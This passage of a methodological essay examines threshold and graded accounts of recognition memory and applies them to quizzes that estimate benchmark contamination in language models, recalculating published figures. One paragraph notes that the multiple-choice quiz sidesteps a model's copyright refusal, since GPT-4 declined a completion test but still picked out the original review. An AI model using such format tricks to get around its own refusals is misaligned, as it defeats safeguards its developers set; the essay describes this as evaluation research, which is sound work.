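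Under the one-high-threshold model, people who don't rank the old word first must have failed to detect it, so among four words they should rank it second a third of the time by luck. More study should make them rank it first more often, but should not affect how often they rank it second when they don't rank it first. If people can also detect some new words as new, the predicted rate is no longer one-third, but more study should still not affect it. In both experiments, however, when people didn't rank the old word first, they ranked it second more often if it was well studied. People who had missed a well-studied word evidently still found it more familiar than the new words.

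This is direct evidence against the "complete information loss" that the correction assumes. It also resembles a multiple-choice recognition test, where a slight preference for the right option is enough to answer correctly.

Starns, Dube and Frelinger found something similar in 2018 by looking at the speed of people's mistakes. Their participants first judged single words as old or new, and then chose between the two words in pairs that included one they had misjudged. They did worse on the pairs if the earlier mistake had been fast. This makes sense on a graded account, because a new word that feels very familiar leads to a quick "old" and is hard to reject the next time. In the two-high-threshold model all mistakes are guesses, so their speed should make no difference to how well people do on the pairs.

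An alternative explanation is that the participants remembered hesitating over a word and used this as a clue that they had got it wrong. They knew that each pair contained an earlier mistake and that they were supposed to correct it.

The two sides therefore registered their predictions and then ran a joint test. Voormann, Rothe-Wulf and colleagues (2021), in *Does speed of recognition predict two-alternative forced-choice performance*, repeated the original procedure with 130 people and gave another 130 an ordinary choice task with no mention of correcting mistakes. The three Freiburg researchers expected the effect to disappear in the ordinary task if the clue caused it, while Starns expected it to remain. The effect remained, with people in the ordinary task choosing correctly in 62% of pairs with a fast mistake and 68% of pairs with a slow one, compared with 63% and 68% in the repeated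 task.

A six-point difference is small, but it appeared in a large study that its critics had helped design. It rules out the idea that mistakes are pure guesses. Discrete states remain possible, because memory could sometimes mislead people into "detecting" a word they never studied. Voormann and colleagues explain that a model with two low thresholds, which allows false detections of both old and new words, makes the same prediction as the graded account if people answer quickly when they think they have detected something.

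### Thresholds that new items can cross

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a low-threshold model in 1963, in response to experiments on faint lights whose results fitted straight lines badly. Memory researchers largely ignored it until Kellen and colleagues applied it to word recognition in 2016. The model has only two states, like the one-high-threshold model, but new items sometimes cross the threshold too. An old word crosses it with probability p, and a new word with a smaller probability q.

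People can respond to these states in a lax way or a cautious way. Lax people say "old" to everything that crosses the threshold and to a share b of everything else, so

H = p + (1 − p)b

F = q + (1 − q)b

Cautious people reject everything below the threshold and accept only a share k of what crosses it, so H = kp and F = kq. The resulting ROC consists of two straight lines that meet where F = q and H = p. With a few noisy measurements, this bent line is hard to tell from a curve.

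Kellen and colleagues fitted the low-threshold model to the data of Dube, Starns and colleagues, where signal detection had outperformed the high-threshold model. With the same number of parameters, the low-threshold model did better than signal detection for 67% of the people in one experiment and 73% in the other. The two models performed about equally well on the ranking data. The low-threshold model can explain the ranking result because a new word may cross the threshold along with the old one and be ranked first by chance.

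Some of the evidence against discrete memory was therefore only evidence against high thresholds. But the low-threshold model has problems too. Kellen and colleagues cite Chen, Starns and Rotello (2015), who found that threshold models fail when an experiment mixes ordinary words with some that people remember almost perfectly. One repair, proposed by Krantz in 1969, adds a third state of absolute certainty that only old items can reach. With enough extra states, however, a discrete memory looks much like a graded one.

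The correction isn't fully reliable under Luce's model either. For lax people, the corrected score is (p − q)/(1 − q) whatever the value of b, so it is stable but a little lower than p. In the first experiment by Dube, Starns and colleagues, the typical estimates for words studied once were p = 0.64 and q = 0.11, which give a corrected score of 60%. For cautious people, the corrected score depends on k. If they accept only half of the words that cross the threshold, it drops to 28% with the same p and q.

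### Where the dispute stands

More recent work has moved towards the view that memory is graded. In *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) derived predictions from five main properties of signal detection models and ran an experiment for each. They also checked whether yes-or-no answers, choices and rankings were related as the theory requires. They conclude that the results give the theory "a strong empirical foundation". Their conclusion is notable because Kellen had co-written several of the strongest papers supporting discrete states.

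Ashby (2024), in *On using the fixed-point property of binary mixtures to discriminate among models*, proposes a further test based on response times. If people's answers come from a mixture of two processes, the distribution of response times is

f(t) = pA(t) + (1 − p)B(t)

where A and B are the distributions for the two processes, and p is the share of answers that come from the process behind A. At any time t where A and B are equal, f has the same value whatever p is. So if extra study changes only p, the response-time curves for words studied once, twice or four times must all cross at the same point, if they cross at all. Signal detection makes no such prediction. Ashby describes the prediction as untested, but it would be a much sharper test than fitting lines and curves to five points.

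McAdoo and colleagues suggest that the mixed evidence could mean recognition is adaptable, and that whether it looks discrete or graded partly depends on other factors, such as the materials. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that a corrected score is independent of caution, since that requires one particular discrete model, which most of the evidence contradicts. Researchers who study visual memory have made a similar assumption on a much larger scale.

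### Counting the objects in a display

In a typical test of visual working memory, people see several coloured circles for half a second. After a blank second, one circle reappears, and they say whether its colour is the same as before. Researchers want to know how many of the circles people can hold in mind, and most often calculate it as

K = N(H − F)

where N is the number of circles, H is how often people say "same" when the colour is the same, and F is how often they say "same" when it has changed.

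This is the two-high-threshold version of the correction multiplied by the number of objects, just as Georgiou and colleagues multiplied the one-high-threshold version by the number of clauses in a story. It assumes that people remember K of the N colours well enough to always know whether one of these has changed, and that they guess about the others. If people see six circles and say "same" to 70% of the unchanged colours and 20% of the changed ones, K is 3.

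The result is easy to understand, and researchers have used it in hundreds of comparisons between people, ages and types of object. But Williams, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *You Cannot "Count" How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory*, argue that it isn't a count of the items people remember. They had 67 people do 300 trials with one, three or six colours and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Any colour that changed was replaced by one from the opposite side of the colour wheel, so nobody had to notice a subtle difference.

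The ROC curves were bowed, and the signal detection model fitted them much better than the threshold model at every display size, with the same number of parameters. The curves were also close to symmetrical, which suggests that people divided their attention fairly evenly among the colours. Confident mistakes rose from 0.7% of trials with one colour to 3.5% with three and 12.1% with six. Such mistakes should be rare if people guess whenever they have no memory of a colour and know that they are guessing.

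All of this depends on confidence ratings, so defenders of discrete memory can reply as they did for word lists. Province and Rouder argued that a rating scale carries "an implicit demand to distribute responses". Adam and Vogel (2017) suggested that people can make errors after consulting their memory, when they translate it into a rating. Williams and colleagues answer that when there was only one colour, nearly everyone used the highest rating almost all the time. People would have to feel the demand to spread out their answers only when there were more colours, which seems unlikely.

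Their next experiment, which did not need ratings, compared two groups. One did an ordinary test, while the other received instructions that encouraged people to say "same" more often if they had been very reluctant to. If K counts objects, it should have stayed the same, because the instructions contained no information about the colours. Instead, K rose by about 30%, while d′ did not increase. A further experiment gave the same result with a different number of colours and a pattern shown after the display to wipe out any lingering image.

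The simple graded account predicts this. If d′ is 1 and there are six colours, relaxing a very strict cut-off from two standard deviations to one raises K from 0.8 to 2.0. The threshold account could also explain the result if the instructions made people try harder, so that they really held more colours. But on that account, better memory should raise d′ and laxer answers should usually lower it, so the two effects would have had to cancel out in both experiments, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

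Defenders of thresholds can also point to some experiments that favoured their view. As with words, these experiments varied people's caution, here by changing how often the colours changed. Williams and colleagues respond that the range of caution was too narrow to tell a line from a curve, and that the researchers compared models using methods that had not been shown to pick out the right one. The criticism about range is fair, but it makes the experiments inconclusive, not evidence for graded memory.

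These findings don't show that people can hold an unlimited number of objects. In one popular theory, people have a fixed number of slots, and the memory in each slot can be more or less precise. If this theory is right, people do hold a definite number of objects, but K will still be wrong because it is calculated as if every memory were perfect. The error matters most when comparing people, since very cautious participants are common in large data sets with many objects per display. Researchers have linked visual working memory to fluid intelligence and reading comprehension, and in studies that measured it with K, the correlations may partly reflect participants' willingness to say "same".

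### Choosing between two items

Brady and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, show that d′ can fail too. They imagine Tim and John, who each see 1,000 objects and then take a test with 1,000 new ones mixed in. Tim says "old" to 900 old objects and 500 new ones, and John to 800 old and 150 new. By H − F, John scores 65% and Tim 40%, and d′ also puts John ahead. But Tim scores lower only because he is less cautious. In the example, if he had used John's cut-off, he would have had 850 hits and 100 false alarms, which is more hits and fewer false alarms than John.

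Brady and colleagues don't include the one-high-threshold correction among the measures they compare, but it ranks the two correctly, more by luck than merit. It gives Tim 80% and John 76%, and would give a more cautious Tim 83%. Tim's invented memories produce a lopsided curve that is nearly straight over this range, whereas the correction was very unstable with a d′ of 1 and equal variances. Nobody can tell from a single pair of rates which situation they are in.

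Brady and colleagues therefore advise researchers who only want to compare memories to ask "which of these two items did you see?" instead of "did you see this item?" They advise researchers who need yes-or-no answers, as in work on eyewitnesses, to measure the whole ROC curve.

People choosing between two items don't need a cut-off, because they only have to pick the one that feels more familiar. A general readiness to say "old" applies to both items and cancels out. Differences in the cut-off between kinds of object also cancel out when both items are the same kind. If people expect to remember boats better than cars, and so demand more familiarity before they call a boat old, this doesn't affect a choice between two boats.

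People may still be biased toward the item on the left when they are unsure, but this lowers accuracy only slightly if the old item is on the left half the time. With a d′ of 1, accuracy falls from 76.0% to 74.7% if people treat the item on the left as half a standard deviation more familiar than it is. They may also choose the first item that feels familiar without considering the other, so Voormann and colleagues showed each word alone for a second before showing the pair. The foil must also be plausible, as in the story experiments.

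Even a perfectly fair choice doesn't show how many items someone remembers. Accuracy of 76.0% with a guessing rate of one half gives a corrected score of 2 × 0.76 − 1, or 52%. For a list of 100 words, the formula that Naim and colleagues used would give 52 words retained. But this person's memory is graded, so no particular 52 words were retained. Every old word is somewhat more familiar than it would otherwise have been, and the 52% reflects how often this makes it more familiar than the foil it is paired with.

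The number of foils therefore affects the result. If the same person has to pick each old word out of four instead of two, one of the three foils is more likely than a single foil to seem more familiar than the old word, and accuracy falls to 55.2%. Correcting for the lower guessing rate of 25% gives 40%, so the person now seems to retain 40 words instead of 52. With an all-or-none memory, both tests would give the same figure, so an experimenter who wants to report a count should first test the same list both ways.

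## A multiple-choice quiz on the exact wording of test items

Language models can take a recognition test too, by picking out the original wording of a benchmark item from several altered versions. Golchin and Surdeanu (2025) designed such a test in *Data Contamination Quiz* and used the high-threshold correction, under a different name, to turn the score into a contamination rate.

The quiz needs only the model's answers, which are single letters, so safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text don't block it. In an older test, the investigator shows a model the beginning of an item and asks it to write the rest. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 refused to do this with a film review, citing copyright, but it picked out the original review in the quiz.

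### How the quiz works

One item in XSum, a benchmark of short news summaries, is about a hotel chain investing £35 million in Edinburgh. Golchin and Surdeanu had GPT-4 write four versions of it by replacing words with synonyms while keeping the meaning and sentence structure. In one version "announced" becomes "revealed", and in another "investing" becomes "spending". They did the same for up to 100 items from each training, validation or test set they studied, and for all 164 items in HumanEval.

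The model then takes two kinds of quiz. Both name the benchmark and ask which option matches one of its items word for word. Option E is always "none of the provided options", and the instructions tell the model to choose E if it doesn't know.

In the first quiz, options A to D are the four rewordings, so E is always right. The wrong answers show which positions the model favours, and this preference can be very strong. On items from MeetingBank, a set of meeting summaries, Meta's Llama 2 chose A 67 times out of 100, C 31 times, B twice, and never D or E.

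In the second quiz, Golchin and Surdeanu replace one rewording with the original. They put it only in positions that the model chose less than a fifth of the time in the first quiz, since using a favoured position would count answers the model would have given anyway. The original stays in the same position for every item in a run, and the model repeats the quiz for each position it tends to avoid. They take the highest share of originals it picks in any run as the "maximum" level of contamination.

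### Cohen's kappa as the threshold correction

For the "minimum" level, Golchin and Surdeanu use Cohen's kappa, which researchers normally use to measure how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of originals that the model picked when they were in its best position, and pₑ is how often it chose that position in the first quiz, when the position held a rewording. For example, GPT-3.5 picked 55% of the originals from IMDB, a set of film reviews, when they were in position C. It had chosen C 16% of the time in the first quiz. Kappa is therefore 0.39/0.84, or 46%, and the reported range is 46% to 55%.

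This is the threshold correction, with pₒ as the observed accuracy and pₑ as the guessing rate. It differs from Cohen's kappa, which derives chance agreement from how often each judge gives each answer. In the second quiz the right answer is always C, so under kappa both the chance agreement and the observed agreement would equal how often the model answers C, and kappa would be zero however well the model did. Golchin and Surdeanu avoid this by measuring guesses in a separate quiz, much as a memory researcher measures false alarms on foils.

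The minimum therefore estimates sd, the contamination rate s times the detection rate d. Golchin and Surdeanu treat it as an estimate of s because they assume a model can recognise any item it has seen verbatim, which sets d to 1. They also need the model to pick an unseen or forgotten original no more often than it picked the rewording in the same position.

### Quizzes on items of known status

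To test the method, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from MeetingBank and, separately, on 1,000 from AuTexTification, a collection of texts for testing detectors of machine-generated writing. Both benchmarks came out in 2023, too late to be in the models' earlier training data. Training made three passes through the items. The researchers then gave each model quizzes of 100 items, in which all, half or none came from the 1,000 used in training. The table gives the minimum and maximum for each quiz.

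| Model and benchmark | All seen | Half seen | None seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 86–87% | 46–49% | 0–3% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 66–70% | 45–48% | 0–5% |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 84–85% | 46–48% | 0–2% |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 73–74% | 44–47% | 0–2% |

The results for half-seen quizzes look excellent but are hard to reconcile with those for fully seen quizzes, which imply detection rates of 66% to 86%. At those rates, sd should be between 33% and 43% when half the items are seen, but every estimate in the middle column is higher.

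The extra points come from false alarms. Golchin and Surdeanu report recall (the share of seen items that the model picked) and precision (the share of its picks that it had seen). For GPT-3.5 on MeetingBank, a recall of 88% means that the model picked 44 of the 50 seen items. A precision of 89.8% means that it made 49 picks in total, so the other five were unseen items. The same arithmetic works for the other three half-seen quizzes.

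| Model and benchmark | Seen originals picked, of 50 | Unseen originals picked, of 50 | Total | Guessing rate used in kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 44 | 5 | 49 | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 35 | 13 | 48 | 6% |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 42 | 6 | 48 | 4% |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 37 | 10 | 47 | 5% |

On AuTexTification, GPT-3.5 missed 15 items it had seen and picked 13 it hadn't. It was wrong about 28 of the 100 items, but the two kinds of error almost cancelled, so the number it picked, 48, was close to the true 50.

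Kappa should have removed the false alarms, but the guessing rate it used was too low. The reported minimum implies that GPT-3.5 chose the relevant position for six of the 100 AuTexTification items in the first quiz. Even if all six were unseen items, that would be only 12% of the 50 unseen items, whereas GPT-3.5 picked the original for 26% of them. It was apparently more likely to choose unseen originals than rewordings.

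With a guessing rate of 26%, the correction gives (0.48 − 0.26)/0.74, or 30%, instead of the published 45%. This is correct for sd, because the detection rate is (0.70 − 0.26)/0.74, or 59%, and half of that is 30%. But 30% is a much worse estimate of contamination than 45%. The published figure is close to 50% because its guessing rate is too low, which offsets the error of setting the detection rate to 1.

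There is no reason to expect this luck at other levels of contamination. If GPT-3.5 always picked 70% of seen originals and 26% of unseen ones, the maximum would be

26% + 44% × s

which equals s only when s is about 46%. A benchmark with 10% contamination would get a maximum of 30%, and one with 90% contamination would get 66%. On MeetingBank, where the rates were 88% and 10%, the errors cancel at 45%. By testing a half-seen benchmark, Golchin and Surdeanu happened to choose a level at which their method looks its best.

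However, this line does not fit the quizzes in which the model had seen none of the items. GPT-3.5 picked at most 5% of the AuTexTification originals in those quizzes, compared with 26% of the unseen originals in the half-seen quiz. The description of the experiment implies that the same trained model took both, and a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. If the untrained model took the none-seen quiz, training may have made the whole benchmark's style more familiar, including the style of items left out of the training. Either way, the false-alarm rate, which the correction depends on, was far from stable.

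The model had seen test items in eight of the 12 quizzes, and in all eight the true value lies outside the reported range. The ranges are narrow because they reflect only the adjustment for guessing. They leave out uncertainty about the detection rate and sampling error, which is about 10 points either way for a score near 50% on 100 items.

The detection rates may also be higher than they would be in practice. The models had just trained on 1,000 items three times, whereas an ordinary benchmark item might appear once or twice in training, followed by trillions of words of other text.

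### Three positions and three detection rates

AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, directly tests the threshold model. In the first quiz on 100 items from the AG News training set, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, E 71 times, and never B, C or D. When the originals were in position B, it picked 88 of them, compared with 80 in C and 75 in D.

The guessing rate is zero in all three positions, so the correction leaves the detection rates at 88%, 80% and 75%. But the quizzes used the same 100 items, and GPT-4's memory of them did not change between quizzes. It must have recognised at least 13 items in position B that it failed to pick in position D.

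The threshold model predicts no such gap, but a graded memory could produce one if answering D takes GPT-4 slightly more familiarity than answering B. On the simplest graded account, with a d′ of 3.5, hit rates of 88% and 75% correspond to false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.2%. A quiz of 100 questions can't distinguish either false-alarm rate from zero.

GPT-4 may give less weight to later options and sometimes overlook an original in position D, as a defender of the threshold model could argue. But the detection rate would then depend partly on the layout of the quiz, and there would still be no single number of items that GPT-4 remembers.

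Golchin and Surdeanu regard the lower scores as underestimates and report the highest. This is reasonable for AG News, since GPT-4 never guessed B, but the resulting range of "88% to 88%" leaves out the scores of 80% and 75% from two other positions. Taking the highest score also tends to inflate the estimate by chance. If the true rate were 80% in each of three positions and the errors were independent, the best of three scores would average about 83%.

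The best score may also come from the position where guessing helps most. On the validation set of WNLI, a set of sentence pairs that test whether one sentence follows from the other, GPT-4 did best when the originals were in position A, picking 51% of them. In the first quiz, it had also chosen the rewording in position A most often, 10% of the time, so the correction lowers the score to 45%. A position with a lower raw score and no guesses could have a higher corrected score, but the method would not use it.

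Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) handled position bias differently in *DE-COP*. Their quiz asks a model to pick the real passage from a book out of four options, where the other three are paraphrases. The model sees each set of options in all 24 possible orders, and its score is the average. Averaging keeps a model from scoring higher just because the real passage is in the position it favors, but it requires 24 questions per passage.

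### When the model writes its own foils

GPT-4 wrote the rewordings for every quiz, including the quizzes used to test GPT-4. A model that can identify its own phrasing could rule out the three rewordings and pick the original without having seen it in training.

Duarte and colleagues tested for this with Claude 2.1, using one set of paraphrases by the closely related Claude 2.0 and another by ChatGPT. They measured how well the scores separated older books, which the model might have seen, from books published in 2023 or later. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a random older book scores higher than a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.948 with Claude's paraphrases and 0.884 with ChatGPT's. The effect on raw scores could be larger, because recognizing its own paraphrases would raise a model's scores on new books as well as old ones,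 and the AUC doesn't change when both rise equally.

A model could also find the original without remembering it, by comparing the options. Each rewording changes some of the original's words, but the rewordings usually change different ones. In the quiz question about the hotels, "announced" appears in the original and one rewording, and "investing" in the original and another. "Revealed", "declared", "allocating" and "spending" appear once each. The original is the option that has most in common with the others.

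The first quiz can't reveal any of these shortcuts because it contains no originals. Golchin and Surdeanu did check whether GPT-4 was just drawn to new options by putting a fresh rewording in position B of the AG News quiz, and GPT-4 still never chose B. But GPT-4 had written that rewording too. The missing control is a quiz that mixes GPT-4's own rewordings with human-written originals it could not have seen.

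GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did take such a quiz on items they had not seen, and picked at most 5% of the originals, so they evidently made little use of the shortcuts there. This makes some of GPT-3.5's results quite convincing, such as its picking 79% of the XSum originals. There is no comparable check for GPT-4, which is better at solving puzzles and took a quiz that included text it had written.

Three experts rated the rewordings of 60 items and judged by majority vote that 95% preserved the meaning well. Nobody asked the experts to find the originals, so their ratings don't show whether the originals stand out. Duarte and colleagues did ask ten people to pick out the real book passages, and they were right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People did better on the new books and the models did better on the old ones, so differences in paraphrase quality probably don't explain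 the models' scores.

The books from 2023 or later are the most useful part of this design because they show how often a model picks a real passage it can't have seen, which is the guessing rate the correction needs. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The older books were mostly bestsellers that are widely quoted online, so a model may have seen passages from them without having been trained on the full books.

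*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) applied the same test to technical books from O'Reilly Media. GPT-4o's scores separated books published before its training cutoff from later ones with an AUC of 0.82 for text that was not publicly available and 0.64 for text that was.

These results are for whole books, each of which combines many passages. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) tested the quiz on 600 passages one at a time, and it scored only about 58 to 63 on a scale where 100 is perfect. This suggests that such a quiz is much better at comparing groups than at identifying the exact items that leaked, though Golchin and Surdeanu describe their own quiz as a way to pinpoint those items. Estimating the contamination rate requires only the group averages, provided that the guessing rate is right.

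### GPT-4's scores and OpenAI's search of its data

Golchin and Surdeanu could compare a few of their results with OpenAI's own search of GPT-4's training data. OpenAI's technical report gave contamination figures of about 25% for HumanEval and 21% for DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. The quiz gave 56% to 57% and 43% to 44%, respectively. Golchin and Surdeanu conclude that the quiz can uncover more contamination than OpenAI found with full access to the data.

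This is possible because OpenAI's search was crude. It looked for matches with three 50-character pieces of each item, so it could miss a copy with different formatting or flag an item that only shared a stock phrase with other text. OpenAI also checked at most 1,000 items per benchmark, so its figures for larger benchmarks are estimates.

But false alarms could also account for much of the difference. If OpenAI's figures were right and GPT-4 recognised everything it had seen, it would have to pick 42% of the unseen HumanEval originals and 29% of the unseen DROP originals to reach its quiz scores. The DROP figure is only slightly above the 26% of unseen originals that GPT-3.5 picked in the half-seen AuTexTification quiz. The HumanEval figure seems less likely, though a model that can spot its own rewordings might reach it.

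If the quiz missed items that GPT-4 had seen, the estimate should be higher. OpenAI had included nearly all of the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, in GPT-4's training data, and the quiz gave 79% for it. If the detection rate were the same for HumanEval, and the guessing rate were right, a minimum of 56% would mean that GPT-4 had seen 71% of the benchmark. The quiz result is therefore compatible with anything from OpenAI's 25% to 71%, depending on the detection and guessing rates, which nobody has measured for GPT-4 on HumanEval.

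Golchin and Surdeanu compared the quiz with the older test in which a model completes an item from its beginning. On the XSum test set, GPT-4 picked 95% of the originals but completed only 7%. This gap doesn't count against the quiz, because the completion test can miss items a model has seen. In the controlled experiment, where GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had seen all 100 items, it found at most one of them.

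### What similar foils do to a model's recognition

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, also found that models recognise far more than they can reproduce. He trained 19 models on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. He compared how predictable a studied sentence and a foil were to each model, and counted the studied sentence as recognised if it was more predictable.

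Orhan used three kinds of foil for these sentences: unrelated sentences from the same blogs, paraphrases, and copies with one word changed, such as "duty" for "obligation". The closer foils were harder to reject, but most models were highly accurate with all three kinds after one exposure and nearly perfect after two or three. The models needed more exposures to complete the sentences. When Orhan then trained one model on news articles, its ability to complete the old sentences dropped sharply within about ten updates, while its ability to recognize them declined much less.

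These scores are higher than the 66% to 87% in the quizzes where GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had seen everything. This may be partly because Orhan chose training settings that maximised memory. He also read the model's probabilities directly, whereas a quiz depends on the model turning a difference in familiarity into the right letter. A model may therefore have a usable trace of an item but fail to pick it in a quiz, so the quiz's detection rate partly measures the model's skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

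Foils made from familiar parts are a greater problem. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a list of invented objects and their locations, then asked whether particular pairs had been on it. Each foil combined an object and a location from different pairs on the list. The list was in the model's prompt, so this tested memory for the current conversation, not for training data.

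Cao and colleagues varied how many pairs each object and location belonged to. When each appeared in 20 pairs instead of one, the hit rate rose only from 97% to 99%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 53%. Seeing the parts more often made the wrong combinations look familiar.

The threshold correction gives 96% at one end and 97% at the other, so it attributes the whole change to guessing. Foils made little difference here because GPT-4.1 recognised nearly everything. With a hit rate of 60%, the same rise in false alarms would have reduced the corrected score from 52% to 16%.

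The model's probabilities look graded. Cao and colleagues calculated the log-odds of "old" against "new" for each pair, where zero means the two answers were equally likely. As the parts became more familiar, the average for foils rose from about −4.7 to 0, and the distribution widened as it moved across zero. One would not expect this pattern from a model that either remembers a pair or has no evidence about it, though the pattern doesn't show that memory for training data is also graded.

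The corrected score and d′ also moved in opposite directions as the test went on. GPT-4.1 answered all the questions in one long conversation, and between the first and last groups of questions its false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 65% while its hit rate rose from 96% to 99%. The corrected score rose from 95% to 97%, but d′ fell from 2.83 to 1.92. An investigator could report that the model's memory had improved slightly or become much worse, depending on the measure. Asking each question in a fresh conversation avoids this drift.

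In another experiment, the model studied lists of related words, such as "thread", "pin" and "eye", and then saw words that were not on the lists. It labeled 11% of the strongly related new words (such as "needle") as old, and 5% of the other new words. Two smaller open-weight models never mislabeled the strongly related words, so the guessing rate for a given set of foils can differ between models.

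### The quiz in 2026

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the quiz on newer models. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) gave it to seven models, using 85 sets of items from eight benchmarks in many languages. GPT-4.1 wrote the rewordings.

The average maximum was 33% for PAWS-X, a set of paraphrase problems, and 31% for MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K. For the other six benchmarks, it was between 15% and 22%. Uppadhyay and colleagues call these figures recognition rates and warn that they are not the fraction of a benchmark that leaked. They also describe taking the maximum as "optimistic".

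They compare the scores with a chance level of 20%, because the quiz has five options. This is probably too high, since the originals go in positions that the model tends to avoid. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged only 2% on AfriMGSM, a version of MGSM in African languages. A score of 15% could therefore include some real recognition, and the model's own answers to the first quiz would give a better estimate of chance than the number of options.

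Models recognised English items more often than others. On AfriMGSM, the average was 46% for English and 15% for the other languages. Models may have seen more of the English items, but GPT-4.1 may also be worse at rewording text in languages it handles less well. In eight of the 85 sets, the rewordings were so close to the originals that the quiz was almost unsolvable, so low scores on those sets can't be used to judge contamination. In other cases, spelling mistakes or changes of meaning could make the rewordings too easy to reject.

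The name of the benchmark also affects the score. AfriMGSM and MGSM share 100 English problems from GSM8K, so Uppadhyay and colleagues could change the name in the question while keeping the items identical. Scores changed by 10 points on average. The change was one point for Aya-Expanse-8B and 23 for Gemma-3-12B. A name could help a model retrieve a real memory or just make it more willing to pick something. In either case, the contamination rate was the same under both names.

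Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, used the quiz to check a new benchmark made from Poland's certification exams for medical specialists. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the rewordings, so none of the five models they tested faced its own writing. These are the ranges for the 480 questions without images:

| Model | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bielik-11B | 16.9% | 27.1% |
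| LLaVA-PLLuM-12B | 14.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 17.4% | 22.9% |

Pokrywka and colleagues conclude that contamination is negligible, which may be right but doesn't follow from their numbers. Taken at face value, a minimum of 17.4% means that GPT-5.4-nano had seen at least 84 of the 480 questions. Only Gemma's score disappears after the correction for guessing. Qwen picked the original wording 11.5% of the time when it was in a position where Qwen had almost never chosen a rewording. With 480 questions, that difference is far too large to be chance.

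Either the models had seen some of the questions or they picked the original wording for another reason, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done with unseen AuTexTification items. Pokrywka and colleagues advise caution because the quiz normally names a well-known benchmark and theirs had no established name, which could make a model less likely to recognise an item it had seen. That would make the estimates too low, so the missing name is not evidence that contamination is negligible.

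The questions come from exam sessions between 2023 and 2026 and are not public before the exam, so a model can't have seen those from sessions after its training cutoff. Its score on these newer questions would be a proper guessing rate for the older ones. If Qwen also picked the original wording of 11% of the newer questions, its score on the older ones would be no evidence of contamination.

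## Naming the faulty file in a software benchmark

Another way to test recognition, which requires no foils, is to ask a question that a model shouldn't be able to answer without prior knowledge. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Each item pairs an issue, a report filed about a public project, with the project's repository (its code files) as it stood before the fix. A model passes if its code changes satisfy tests that it can't see.

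The items come from SWE-bench, a larger 2023 set drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. To make SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, then removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

Liang and colleagues gave models a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked for the full path of the file that contained the problem. Large projects have hundreds of files, so a blind guess would almost never be right.

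### From 76% to three different estimates

The study covered ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified, naming the right file for 76% of the items. Liang and colleagues also tested the models on issues from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects, and SWE-bench items outside Verified. The table shows the 76% after the threshold correction, using the best accuracy on each of these other sets as the guessing rate. The intervals account only for sampling error.

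| Comparison set | Issues | Best accuracy | Corrected figure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside projects | 245 | 53% | 49% | 38% to 59% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 68% | 25% | 6% to 44% |
| Other SWE-bench items | 200 | 71% | 17% | −5% to 39% |

The guessing rate should come from the same model as the 76%, but the best model on each comparison set may not have been o3. If o3 named only 45% of the files in the outside projects, for example, the first corrected figure would be 56%. The choice of comparison set matters more, since it changes the estimate by a factor of almost three.

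The 49% can't be taken as the share of Verified that o3 had seen, because the same calculation gives (0.68 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 32%, for the newer issues, most of which the models had probably never seen in training. Something other than having seen the issue must make the files in SWE-bench's projects easier to name.

### Famous projects make poor comparisons with less famous ones

The most likely explanation is that the models' training data included more material about these projects. A model trained many times on a project's code, documentation and tutorials can predict roughly where everything is. One Verified item is about a needless database query made by `ModelBackend.authenticate()`. The file to change is `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, and a programmer who works with Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, could probably name it without having heard of the bug.

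Liang and colleagues call the advantage on SWE-bench's projects "repository-bias memorization" and the further advantage on Verified items "instance-specific" memorization. Scores rise 15 points from the outside projects (53%) to the newer issues, and another 8 points from the newer issues to Verified (76%), so most of the gap seems to reflect knowledge of the projects.

This is the same problem as using untypical actions as foils for typical ones in the lecture experiment by Nakamura and colleagues. Even if the outside projects are popular, they could appear less often in the training data than SWE-bench's projects, or have less predictable layouts. Either would make the guessing rate too low for Verified and the corrected figure too high.

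The outside projects could also make the estimate too low, because they are public and the models may have seen some of their issues and fixes. If a model had seen every item in both sets and remembered them equally well, the corrected figure would be zero.

Newer issues from the same projects are a better comparison, since they hold the project's fame constant and a model can't have seen issues from after its training cutoff. But developers move and rename files, so a model's knowledge of a project may be slightly out of date for newer issues. This would lower the guessing rate and make the 25% figure too high.

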